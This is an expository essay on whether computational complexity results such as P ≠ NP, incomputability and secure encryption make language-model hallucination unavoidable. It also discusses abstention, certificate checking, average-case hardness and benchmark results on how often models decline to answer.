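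A real developer cannot choose just any circuit, because a training procedure has to produce the network. If that procedure runs in polynomial time, training and answering together form one program, possibly randomized, and the assumption about BPP is enough. The assumption about P/poly is needed only if training may use unlimited time or outside help.

### One model with a fixed context window

All these classes concern inputs that grow without bound, but a deployed model has a context window, a fixed limit on how many tokens it can process. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a model can receive only a finite number of different full-length prompts, at most about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$.

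As with formulas of limited length, P ≠ NP therefore doesn't imply that this particular model makes any errors. Proving that it does would require a lower bound at a definite size, for example that no circuit with fewer than $10^{20}$ gates gives the right answer for every 3-SAT formula with 100 variables. Theorists are nowhere near proving this. The single-layer bound of Peng and colleagues is unusual because it applies to a network and a prompt of definite size.

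A formula with 100 variables also shows how little one can infer from the number of possibilities. Its table has about $10^{30}$ rows, but theorists know a randomised method for 3-SAT, a refinement of an algorithm by Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, that takes about $1.307^n$ steps in the worst case. For 100 variables,

$$1.307^{100} \approx 4 \times 10^{11},$$

up to smaller factors that the bound leaves out. At a billion steps a second, that would take about seven minutes, compared with some 40 trillion years for the full table.

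A model could not carry out this method in its chain of thought, because at one token per step it would fill a 256,000-token context window more than 1.6 million times. It might still answer correctly for every formula of this size, since many formulas need far fewer steps than the worst case and a better method may exist. The running time of OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm grows more slowly for large numbers of variables, but that growth rate doesn't determine its speed at 100 variables.

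### Calling a SAT solver

A model that can run other software can write the formula in a SAT solver's input format, run the solver and report the result. Llama-3.2-3B performs at least 6.4 billion operations for every token it writes, whereas a solver may need only a few for a simple step. Computations that would be impractical for the model to write out as text can therefore finish in minutes.

Vishal Sikka accepts this kind of remedy. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes him telling Wired that "a pure LLM has this inherent limitation" but that developers can build components around it to overcome the limit. He is right that such components can overcome the $N^2 \cdot d$ limit in his paper. A solver can also remove errors from careless reasoning if the model translates the user's question into the correct formula.

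The worst-case limit remains, because the model and the solver together are still one program. If the solver has a polynomial time limit and the system must then say yes or no, the argument from P ≠ NP applies to the whole system. Removing the time limit can remove the errors, but if P ≠ NP there is no polynomial bound on how long the user may have to wait.

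## Whether a model that may say "I don't know" must still err

The argument from P ≠ NP applies only to a model that must answer yes or no to every formula. A chatbot can also reply "I don't know", and P ≠ NP does not imply that a model with this option ever gives a wrong answer.

### Soundness and coverage

In Imamura's definitions for yes-or-no questions, a model can answer yes, answer no or abstain, and abstaining does not count as a hallucination. The model is sound if every yes or no it gives is right. It covers a set of questions if it answers yes or no to all of them.

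A program that always prints "I don't know" is sound, because it never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless because it answers no questions. The important issue is how many questions a sound model can answer.

A table of stored answers can replace any finite number of abstentions, just as it can correct any finite number of errors. So if P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time model abstains on infinitely many formulas.

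The table could correct errors and fill in abstentions at the same time, so P ≠ NP guarantees only that a model's errors and abstentions together are infinite. A model that has to answer therefore makes infinitely many errors, while a sound model, which never answers wrongly, abstains infinitely often instead.

There is also no sound polynomial-time model with the greatest possible coverage. A developer can always take a formula that the model declines, work out the answer slowly, and store it.

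### A model that checks its answers

A sound model for SAT is easy to build. Given a formula, it works as follows:

1. It spends a limited time looking for a satisfying assignment. If it finds a candidate, it tests the candidate against every clause and answers yes if all of them pass.
2. It spends a limited time looking for a proof that no assignment works. If it finds a candidate, it checks every line and answers no if all of them pass.
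3. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know".

The candidates can come from anywhere, including a language model that is often wrong. A bad candidate fails the check and costs only time, so the soundness of the whole system depends on the checker alone. Developers can replace the language model with a better one, and this may increase coverage without any risk of new errors. (The check applies to the formula. If the system has mistranslated the user's question, the answer may still be wrong for the user.)

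Checking a yes answer takes one pass over the clauses, but a no answer needs a different kind of certificate. One common kind uses a rule called resolution. If one clause contains B and another contains "not B", any assignment that satisfies both also satisfies the clause made from all their other terms. In the dinner puzzle, "A or B" and "not B or A" give "A".

With the extra rule that the three guests must not all come, the dinner puzzle has no solution. Resolution proves this in seven lines:

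| Line | Clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | (A or B or C) and (not C or B) |
| 2 | A | line 1 and (not B or A) |
| 3 | C | line 2 and (not A or C) |
| 4 | B | line 3 and (not C or B) |
| 5 | not B or not C | line 2 and (not A or not B or not C) |
| 6 | not C | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | (no terms left) | lines 3 and 6 |

No assignment can satisfy a clause with no terms, so no assignment satisfies the original formula. The seven-line proof is barely shorter than the eight-row table, but the same kind of proof for a ring of 100 guests needs only 298 lines, while the table would have about $10^{30}$ rows.

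Other formulas have much longer proofs. One example encodes the claim that 11 guests can each have a chair to themselves when there are only 10 chairs. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs against claims of this kind grow exponentially with the number of chairs. A person can refute the claim at once by counting, and a checker that accepts counting as a rule could accept a short proof. But nobody knows a set of rules that gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof.

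Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that a set of rules giving every unsatisfiable formula a proof of polynomial length exists exactly when NP equals co-NP. If NP and co-NP differ, then whatever rules the checker accepts, infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas have no such proof. The model must decline all but finitely many of these, whatever search method it uses. If NP equals co-NP but P does not equal NP, every formula has a short certificate showing whether it is satisfiable, but the model must still decline infinitely many formulas because it cannot always find the certificate in time.

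### Questions that no sound model can cover

Imamura asks what a sound model can answer if it has no time limit but must always stop eventually. His theorem concerns two sets of questions, each of which a program can list. The right answer is yes for every question in the first set and no for every question in the second. Some such pairs are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always stops can answer yes throughout the first set and no throughout the second, however it handles other questions. For these pairs, a sound model must therefore decline at least one question in the two sets.

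The question "Does this program print 'yes' when given its own text?" shows why. The first set contains the programs that print "yes", and the second contains those that print "no". Some programs do neither, for instance because they run forever, and the model is allowed to abstain on those.

Suppose a model F always stops and is right about every program in both sets. As in the halting-problem proof, a programmer could then write a program D that runs F on any program it receives, then prints "no" if F answers yes and "yes" if F answers no or abstains. When D receives its own text, F can avoid an error only by abstaining. But D then prints "yes", so it belongs to the first set, which contradicts the assumption that F is right about every program in that set.

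Imamura's own example is a consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. The axioms prove some sentences, refute others, and leave some undecided. No program that always stops can answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the undecided ones.

This is surprising, because every provable or refutable sentence has a finite proof or refutation, which a program could find by checking all possible proofs in order. But the search never ends for an undecided sentence, and no general method can determine when to give up. Imamura points out that a program could answer all the provable and refutable sentences correctly if it could run forever on the rest. He does not count this as abstaining, since a user who is still waiting has not received an "I don't know".

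He derives the theorem from classical results and claims no new mathematics. He also warns that it is a worst-case result, which does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate or compare ways of deciding when to abstain. Like the version without abstention, the theorem does not apply to SAT.

Encryption gives a polynomial-time version of the theorem. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a single 0 or 1 using random digits, and those digits serve as a certificate of which bit the message contains. A sound polynomial-time model that covered every valid message would break the encryption, so if the encryption is secure, the model must decline some messages even though each has a short certificate. This argument assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

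### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Anyone who knows that F is sound can work out what D does, although F cannot. F would be wrong if it answered yes, so it does not answer yes, and D therefore prints "yes". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn this gap into a theorem about AI systems. It depends on three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. This is the same as soundness.
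- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

According to the theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. The main proof uses a program built from the system itself, much like D. If the system is accurate, the program stops on every input, but the system can never report this without contradicting itself. People who trust the system can prove in a few lines that the program always stops.

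Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, without relying on any unproved conjecture. For any number of steps $T$, they construct a program that queries the system on whether the program itself will still be running after $T$ steps. The program stops at once if the system answers yes and runs forever otherwise. Any yes or no given in slightly fewer than $T$ steps would therefore be false, so an accurate system limited to that time must abstain. If $T$ is a trillion, the system needs almost a trillion steps to answer a question that people who trust it can settle with a short proof.

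A further version requires loose calibration instead of accuracy. When a system answers "halts" with some probability, that probability must be within 0.25 of the program's true chance of halting. For any such system that always stops, some program halts with at least 99% probability, but the system always abstains on it.

Humans have an advantage in these proofs only because they trust the system to be accurate. If it isn't, the short proof is worthless. Any other program that made the same assumption could produce the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that developers could build a new system that solves the troublesome problem, but the new system would have a troublesome problem of its own. People have similar blind spots. For example, Ann cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence", but Ben can.

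The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since failing on a single problem disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior overall. Their theorem limits which problems an accurate system can solve, but does not force it to give a wrong answer.

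### The same problem in different words

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They define consistent reasoning as correctly answering differently worded versions of the same problem. They prove that, on some problems in basic arithmetic, any AI that always answers and tries to reason consistently will hallucinate (give a wrong but plausible answer) infinitely often.

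In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. The goal is to divide the time between the treatments so that the total time is as short as possible. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If both treatments delivered 1/2 per second, any division of the two seconds between them would be right.

The difficulty comes from how a question may state the numbers. Following Alan Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a program describe a number by printing closer and closer approximations to it. A program that has printed 0.5000 so far may be describing exactly one half, or a number that differs from one half at the millionth digit.

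Suppose the second rate is always 1/2 and only the first varies. If each problem has only one wording, some AI is always right. It stores the wording in which the rates are equal, and for every other wording it computes digits until they show that the rates differ. But if a question may use any wording, infinitely many programs describe 1/2, and no AI can recognise them all.

In a simplified version of the argument, a questioner exploits this by describing the first rate with a program that contains a copy of the AI. The program prints digits of 1/2 while it simulates the AI's answer to this same question. If the AI gives the first treatment at least half the time, the program then makes the first rate slightly smaller than 1/2, and otherwise slightly larger. Either way, the right answer is to use only the treatment that the AI did not favour. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that such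 a question, written in the programming language MATLAB, needs at most about 3,300 more characters than the AI's code.

They also describe an AI that avoids these errors. It takes a time limit along with the question, and within that limit it either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know". For the two treatments, it could compare the digits of their rates until time ran out, and it would always say "I don't know" if the rates were equal. With a long enough limit, it answers any question that has a single right answer. They prove that no AI can do this without some kind of limit, because it cannot determine in general which questions it will never settle.

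The paradox holds even for a computer with unlimited time and memory, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP. Users who write their numbers as ordinary fractions or decimals never ask the questions that cause it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that detecting these errors is harder than solving the original problems, and that no randomised checker can beat a coin toss on every question. SAT is different, because a yes answer that comes with an assignment can be checked in a single pass over the clauses.

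### The reply that a useful model must answer something

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. But they argue that a "useful" model must eventually answer some question outside its training data, however many times it says "I don't know" first. Once it does, the diagonal construction can produce an answer key that contradicts its answer, so the model hallucinates "in some formal world".

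The certificate-checking model is a counterexample if the questions are about SAT. It answers questions about infinitely many formulas it has never seen, such as every formula whose satisfying assignment is easy to find. An answer key that contradicted one of those answers would have to list a formula as unsatisfiable despite a checkable assignment that satisfies it. Such a key exists as a mathematical function, but it would be the wrong answer key for SAT.

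The reply is much stronger for questions that can be answered only from the training data, such as where a new film belongs in a ranking. A model that answers them without the data is guessing, and its guess will be wrong for at least one possible ranking.

The remark also conflicts with the paper's own formal definition, under which "I don't know" counts as a hallucination on every SAT question because it differs from both yes and no. If abstentions count as hallucinations, the table of hallucination-prone problems is correct to include SAT. If they do not, as the remark suggests, P ≠ NP no longer guarantees hallucination.

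Unlike the answers a SAT checker verifies, answers to most of what people ask a chatbot have no certificate that a program can check in full. A model that declined everything it could not prove would decline nearly all of these questions, which limits how useful a perfectly sound chatbot would be. Developers can choose to accept some errors so that the model answers more questions, but P ≠ NP does not force them to.

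### Whether real models know when to decline

Outside mathematics, a model has to judge from its own uncertainty whether to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, as when a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but does not mention the dog's weight.

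The models abstained correctly almost always on some sets of questions and almost never on others. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that size made almost no difference. Two models with further training in reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their chain of thought. Allowing a longer chain of thought generally improved accuracy on questions with answers but reduced abstention on those without.

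More computation, then, did not make these models better at recognising what they could not answer. However, the models date from the period of GPT-4o and o1, and another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, agreeing with human judges 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention. Training models to be helpful may be one reason they did not abstain more often. In its review of earlier research, *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that such training consistently suppresses refusals, even when a question has no answer.

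A model's hallucination rate can depend as much on its willingness to abstain as on its knowledge. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on descriptions of people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

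The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both sides of this trade-off with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets nothing for abstaining, which is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence target of 0.5. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

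Scores have risen a great deal since then. In April 2026 the best was 33, and in early September it was 44. On the revised version of the test from October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how three of the models divided their responses:

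| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026, earlier questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised questions) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised questions) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April but ranked third, because it so often gave a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". Claude Fable 5.1 is now the most accurate. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

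Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, at 4%. A low rate does not imply much knowledge, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, but ranked far from the top for accuracy.

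## How many questions the argument reaches, and which ones

The argument from P ≠ NP implies that a model forced to answer yes or no is wrong about infinitely many formulas, but these may be a tiny part of what people ask. The argument doesn't give the share of questions that a model gets wrong, which benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience report.

Suppose half of the formulas people ask about fill one page, a quarter fill two pages, an eighth fill three, and so on. A model that is wrong about every formula longer than 100 pages is wrong about infinitely many formulas. But the chance that a given question is about one of them is $2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$.

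### Counting the errors at each length

The stronger result that Hemaspaandra and Williams describe, about the number of errors at each input length, applies to every NP-hard problem. If a polynomial-time procedure for any one of them made at most $n^3$ errors on inputs of each length $n$, or even $n^{100}$, then P would equal NP.

For SAT, the proof uses a vote. Suppose we add a new guest, Dora, to the dinner puzzle, with either the rule "Dora must come" or the rule "Dora must stay away". She appears in no other rule, so neither rule changes whether the puzzle has a solution. Adding 31 such guests gives $2^{31}$ versions of the puzzle, just over two billion, all with the same answer and, in a suitable notation, the same length.

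Suppose a formula can be rewritten as many different formulas of length 1,000 that all have the same answer, and the model is wrong about at most $1{,}000^3$, or one billion, formulas of that length. Given just over two billion of these versions, the model answers most of them correctly, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The number of versions needed grows only polynomially with length, so the vote would decide SAT in polynomial time without errors, and P would equal NP. Uwe Schöning proved this in the 1980s for problems whose instances can be rewritten this way, and Mitsunori Ogihara and Osamu Watanabe extended it to every NP-hard problem in 1991.

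By the theorem, the number of errors exceeds any given polynomial at infinitely many input lengths, though not necessarily at every length. Larger limits on the number of errors have less dramatic consequences, as the table shows for inputs made of zeros and ones. There are about $10^{301{,}030}$ such inputs of length one million.

| Limit on errors at length $n$ | Errors at $n$ = 1,000,000 | Share of all inputs | Consequence if a polynomial-time procedure stays within the limit |
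|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{10}$ | $10^{60}$ | $10^{-300{,}970}$ | P = NP |
| $n^{\log_2 n}$ | about $10^{120}$ | about $10^{-300{,}910}$ | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, with a running time such as $n^{\log n}$ |
| $2^{\sqrt n}$ | about $10^{301}$ | about $10^{-300{,}729}$ | Nothing surprising, because simple procedures achieve this for some NP-complete problems |

The problems in the last row are artificial ones made by adding filler to the inputs of an ordinary NP-complete problem, as in the earlier example of a program that is almost always right without doing any work. Errors probably cannot be much rarer than this, because Harry Buhrman and John Hitchcock proved in 2008 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if the number of errors on inputs of length $n$ stayed below $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ at large enough $n$.

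Even if there were $10^{301}$ errors, someone who had tested a billion random inputs of this length every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found one.

Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that the same results apply to a procedure that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes says "Don't Know". If P ≠ NP, the number of formulas that such a model declines to answer must also exceed every polynomial at infinitely many lengths, provided the model runs in polynomial time.

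### Which formulas people ask about

A method can fail on a small share of all possible inputs but a large share of the questions people ask, or the other way around. Hemaspaandra and Williams wrote in 2012 that SAT solvers needed exponential time on certain random formulas. A solver that had to stop after a polynomial number of steps would therefore fail on a very large share of inputs. Yet engineers were using SAT solvers successfully on a wide variety of industrial problems, including checks on parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

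Industrial formulas tend to be repetitive. An airline has many routes but few types of aircraft, so a formula describing its timetable repeats the same rules for route after route. Hemaspaandra and Williams consider whether this makes such formulas easy to solve, but repetition alone is probably not enough. If some method could solve all highly repetitive formulas in quasi-polynomial time, then EXP and NEXP, two classes of exponential-time problems, would be the same, which most theorists doubt. The formulas about guests and chairs are also repetitive, and their resolution proofs are very long.

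### Finding a model's errors

A deliberate search may easily find errors that are too rare to find by chance. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that if NP is not contained in BPP, then for every randomised polynomial-time procedure for SAT, an efficient program can generate random formulas on which the procedure often errs.

For a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, P ≠ NP is enough. At infinitely many lengths, an efficient program can produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the model gets wrong. The program works as follows:

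1. It uses the model's yes-or-no answers to search for a satisfying assignment, settling one guest at a time. If P ≠ NP, there are infinitely many lengths $n$ at which this search fails on some satisfiable formula. Otherwise, a table of exceptions would make it a perfect algorithm.
2. For such a length, it writes a longer formula, $\Psi_n$, that encodes the statement "some formula of length $n$ has a satisfying assignment that the search does not find". Cook and Levin's method makes this possible, because a polynomial-time program can check any example.
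3. It asks the model about $\Psi_n$. If the model answers no, it is wrong, because the statement is true.
4. If the model answers yes, the program searches for an assignment that satisfies $\Psi_n$. When the search succeeds, the assignment spells out a satisfiable formula on which the search fails. Either the model answers no to that formula, which is an error, or the search for its solution gets stuck.
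5. A search gets stuck when the model says that a formula has a solution but that neither value of the next letter leads to one. The three answers are inconsistent, so at least one of them is wrong.

Picking one of the three formulas at random gives at least a 1/3 chance of an error. For randomised procedures, Gutfreund and colleagues proved a lower bound of nearly 1/6 on the error rate. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raised that bound to nearly 1/3.

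The program needs the model's complete code and parameters, though not a better SAT solver than the model. It also has to describe the model's computation step by step inside $\Psi_n$. Even a small model performs billions of operations for every token, so the formula would be far too long for any current context window. The theorem therefore does not give an ordinary user a usable list of trick questions. It also does not specify which lengths work. A model that may abstain can reply "I don't know" to all three formulas.

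The formulas depend on the model, so a retrained model requires new ones. Gutfreund and colleagues stress that they did not find one efficient source whose formulas are hard for every procedure, and cryptography requires at least such a source.

### What "hard on typical questions" means

Average-case complexity concerns a problem together with a distribution of inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity* that if a problem is hard in the worst case, every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, whereas if it is hard on average, every efficient algorithm fails on a set of inputs that has a noticeable probability.

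The mean running time is a poor measure of typical difficulty. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every string of $n$ zeros and ones except one, on which it takes $2^n$. Because there are $2^n$ strings, the exception adds only one step to the mean. If another computer takes the square of the original number of steps, the exception takes $4^n$ steps and adds $2^n$ to the mean, although the algorithm is still fast on all the other inputs.

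Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem by allowing very long running times if they are rare enough. An equivalent definition uses an errorless heuristic, which must output either the right answer or "fail". The user chooses the largest acceptable probability of failure, $f$, and the running time may grow only polynomially in $n/f$. Cutting failures from one input in 100 to one in 1,000 can multiply the limit on running time by 10, 100 or another fixed power of ten, depending on the polynomial.

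An errorless heuristic is a sound model with a limit on how often it abstains. Bogdanov and Trevisan also define heuristics that may answer wrongly on a small share of inputs. Tossing a coin instead of abstaining turns the first kind into the second. If a sound model abstains on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the coin is wrong on about half of those, so the new model errs on about 5% of all questions.

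### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, as far as anyone can prove. Some of them contain one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes may be an example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

| World | What is true there | What it means for hard questions |
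|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | An efficient procedure can answer every SAT question correctly |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but problems in NP are easy on typical inputs | Hard questions exist, but people rarely come across them |
| Pessiland | Some problems in NP are hard on typical inputs, but one-way functions do not exist | Hard questions are common, but nobody can efficiently generate them together with their answers |
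| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | People can set hard questions whose answers they know, and send secret messages if they already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Strangers can also exchange secret messages over a public channel |

P ≠ NP rules out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, a language model could be wrong about infinitely many formulas without causing much trouble in practice.

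This and the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because they put the choices in a different order. In Heuristica, somebody first picks an efficient source of questions, and a developer can then build a procedure that does well on it. In the theorem, the developer first picks a procedure, and a questioner then builds a source on which that procedure does badly.

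A single distribution works against every procedure. Bogdanov and Trevisan give a proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, based on the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Roughly, the distribution favours strings with short descriptions. "The first formula of length $n$ that this procedure gets wrong" is a short description, so that formula has a noticeable probability. If a polynomial-time procedure had an error rate of at most $1/n^3$ on this distribution (one in a million at length 100), the problem would be in P. However, there may be no efficient way to draw formulas from this distribution, so it need not resemble any source of questions that people encounter.

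### Why P ≠ NP is not known to be enough

To rule out Heuristica, one could try to show that a procedure that works on typical inputs can be used to solve every input. This is possible for the permanent, the number computed from a square table in the VP versus VNP problem. Suppose a model correctly computes the permanents of nearly all random $n$-by-$n$ tables, working with remainders after division by a large prime. To find the permanent of a particular table $A$, choose a random table $R$ and ask the model about

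$$A + R,\quad A + 2R,\quad \dots,\quad A + (n+1)R.$$

Each of these tables looks completely random on its own, so the model probably gets all of their permanents right. The permanent of $A + tR$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so $n + 1$ values determine it. Setting $t = 0$ then gives the permanent of $A$.

Nobody has found a method like this for an NP-complete problem. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that a method whose questions each look like a random input would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Bogdanov and Trevisan later extended this to questions with any distribution, as long as the method chooses all its questions in advance and works with any procedure that is good on typical inputs. A method might still exist that chooses each question based on earlier answers, or that uses the procedure's code, as Gutfreund and colleagues do.

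Miklós Ajtai partly succeeded in 1996. He described a problem about geometric grids called lattices and proved that its typical cases are at least as hard as the worst cases of a related lattice problem. Researchers have since built encryption schemes on results of this kind, but the worst-case problems behind them are not known to be NP-complete.

Even less is known about how hard ordinary logical formulas are. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that researchers believe random SAT formulas are hard for some numbers of clauses, but that no theorem supports this. Researchers can use the theory to identify problems that are hard on average if any problem in NP is, but either the problem or its distribution is artificial. These results reveal little about the formulas that a scheduler or a chip designer would write.

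### Encrypted messages

In the encryption example of Kalai and colleagues, two people use a secure scheme with a shared secret key, and a model without the key answers questions of the form "What is the decryption of this text?" The training text contains only correct answers to such questions and never "I don't know", although the model may give that reply without making an error.

An encryption scheme is secure if no efficient program can tell a genuine pair of message and encrypted text from a mismatched pair much better than by guessing at random. A program $\beta$-breaks the scheme if it misjudges at most $(1-\beta)/2$ of an equal mix of genuine and mismatched pairs. With $\beta = 0.01$, it misjudges at most 49.5% of them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

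This is the Is-It-Valid test again, with decryptions in place of birthdays. If the model's probabilities do not $\beta$-break the scheme, twice its error rate on the test exceeds $1 - \beta$. The general bound then gives

$$\text{err} \ge 1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|M| - 1} - \delta,$$

where $|M|$ is the number of possible messages and $\delta$ is the measure of miscalibration from before. With $2^{128}$ possible messages, the fraction is about $6 \times 10^{-39}$. If $\beta = 0.01$, the model's error rate is therefore at least about $0.99 - \delta$.

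The result depends heavily on $\delta$, as three models that know nothing about the key show:

| Model | $\delta$ | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a message at random | 0 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| Says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks at random | 0.5 | 0.49 | almost 0.5 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | none | 0 |

The last row shows the always-abstaining model from before, but $\delta$ is now 1 because this training text never contains "I don't know". The formula then gives −0.01, which guarantees nothing. The decryption is equally hard in every row. That difficulty prevents the models from giving the right answer, but whether they give a wrong one depends on how closely they imitate text that always contains an answer.

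The argument assumes that one can efficiently calculate the probability a model gives each possible reply. This is true of a base model that replies directly, but not of a model that first writes a chain of thought. A simpler argument covers that case. If the model often deciphered encrypted messages correctly, an eavesdropper could run it to break the encryption, so nearly all its replies to these messages must be wrong answers or abstentions.

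The assumption that encryption with a short, reused key can be secure is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, an eavesdropper with a few known messages could quickly work out a key that fits them, just as a fast test for satisfiability can be used to find a guest list. In Impagliazzo's terms, the decryption example needs at least Minicrypt. Kalai and colleagues call the example stylised, and few people ask chatbots to decipher messages without the key.

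### Making hallucination negligible

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Atsushi Suzuki and three colleagues accept that every model has infinitely many errors in the formal sense. They strengthen the theorem of Xu and colleagues by constructing a single, uncomputable answer key on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. But they deny that such proofs explain errors in practice. They prove that a training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are.

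The theorem has three conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training question comes with an acceptable answer.
- There are enough training examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs some information about how often long questions occur.

The proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores each question in its training data with the answer and returns a blank reply to any other question. As the training data grows, it includes nearly every question users are likely to ask, and the infinitely many questions it leaves out have a very small total probability.

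The amount of data needed to keep hallucinations rare grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suppose questions use 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. By the formula in the proof, being 99% sure of a hallucination rate below 1% would take about $10^{34}$ examples, far more than people have ever written. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. For any method with too little data, there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions that make it wrong at least half the time on average. They argue that practical models should need much less data, because real language has regularities that a model can exploit. Their theorem does not use these regularities, because it has to hold for every possible set of correct answers.

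Someone who thinks hallucination is inevitable could therefore object that the theorem shows hallucination is negligible only with an amount of data that nobody will ever have. The condition about correct answers is also difficult to meet when the questions are hard. To train a model on SAT this way, somebody has to solve the training formulas first, so the computation has only moved from the model to whoever prepares the data.

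Even a small probability of error may also be too high. A service that answers a billion questions a day with one error per million gives 1,000 wrong answers a day. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable level depends on the application. They draw a comparison with data compression, where Claude Shannon's source coding theorem allows much shorter files if we accept a tiny chance of losing information, which engineers usually treat as negligible.

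The theorem also requires that the distribution of questions stay the same after training. If users start asking about new subjects, or a questioner designs formulas for a particular model as Gutfreund and colleagues do, the guarantee no longer holds.

These objections limit the positive result, but they do not restore the diagonal argument's practical importance, because that argument does not show how often people will ask the questions on which a model fails. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that frequent hallucinations must come from the data or the algorithm, and they list computational complexity among the algorithm's possible problems. Their criticism is therefore compatible with an explanation based on hard problems, provided that the problems are hard on the questions people actually ask.

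## How language models do on NP-hard problems in tests

Language models make many mistakes on NP-hard problems, including ones small enough for a computer to solve by checking every possibility. They also fail on problems that have fast algorithms, and some models do better on an NP-hard task than on a polynomial-time task of the same size. At the sizes researchers have tested, a problem's complexity class poorly predicts whether a model will get it wrong.

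Tests on NP-hard problems can show whether the difficulty of these problems explains the errors people observe, but they cannot confirm or refute the argument from P ≠ NP, because that argument concerns inputs that grow without bound.

### Listing strings

In the earliest of these experiments, Xu and colleagues asked models to list every string of a given length made from two or three letters. Each model had three attempts and succeeded if at least one list was complete, even if it contained duplicates.

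| Model | Longest strings listed, two letters (tested up to 7) | Longest strings listed, three letters (tested up to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5 |

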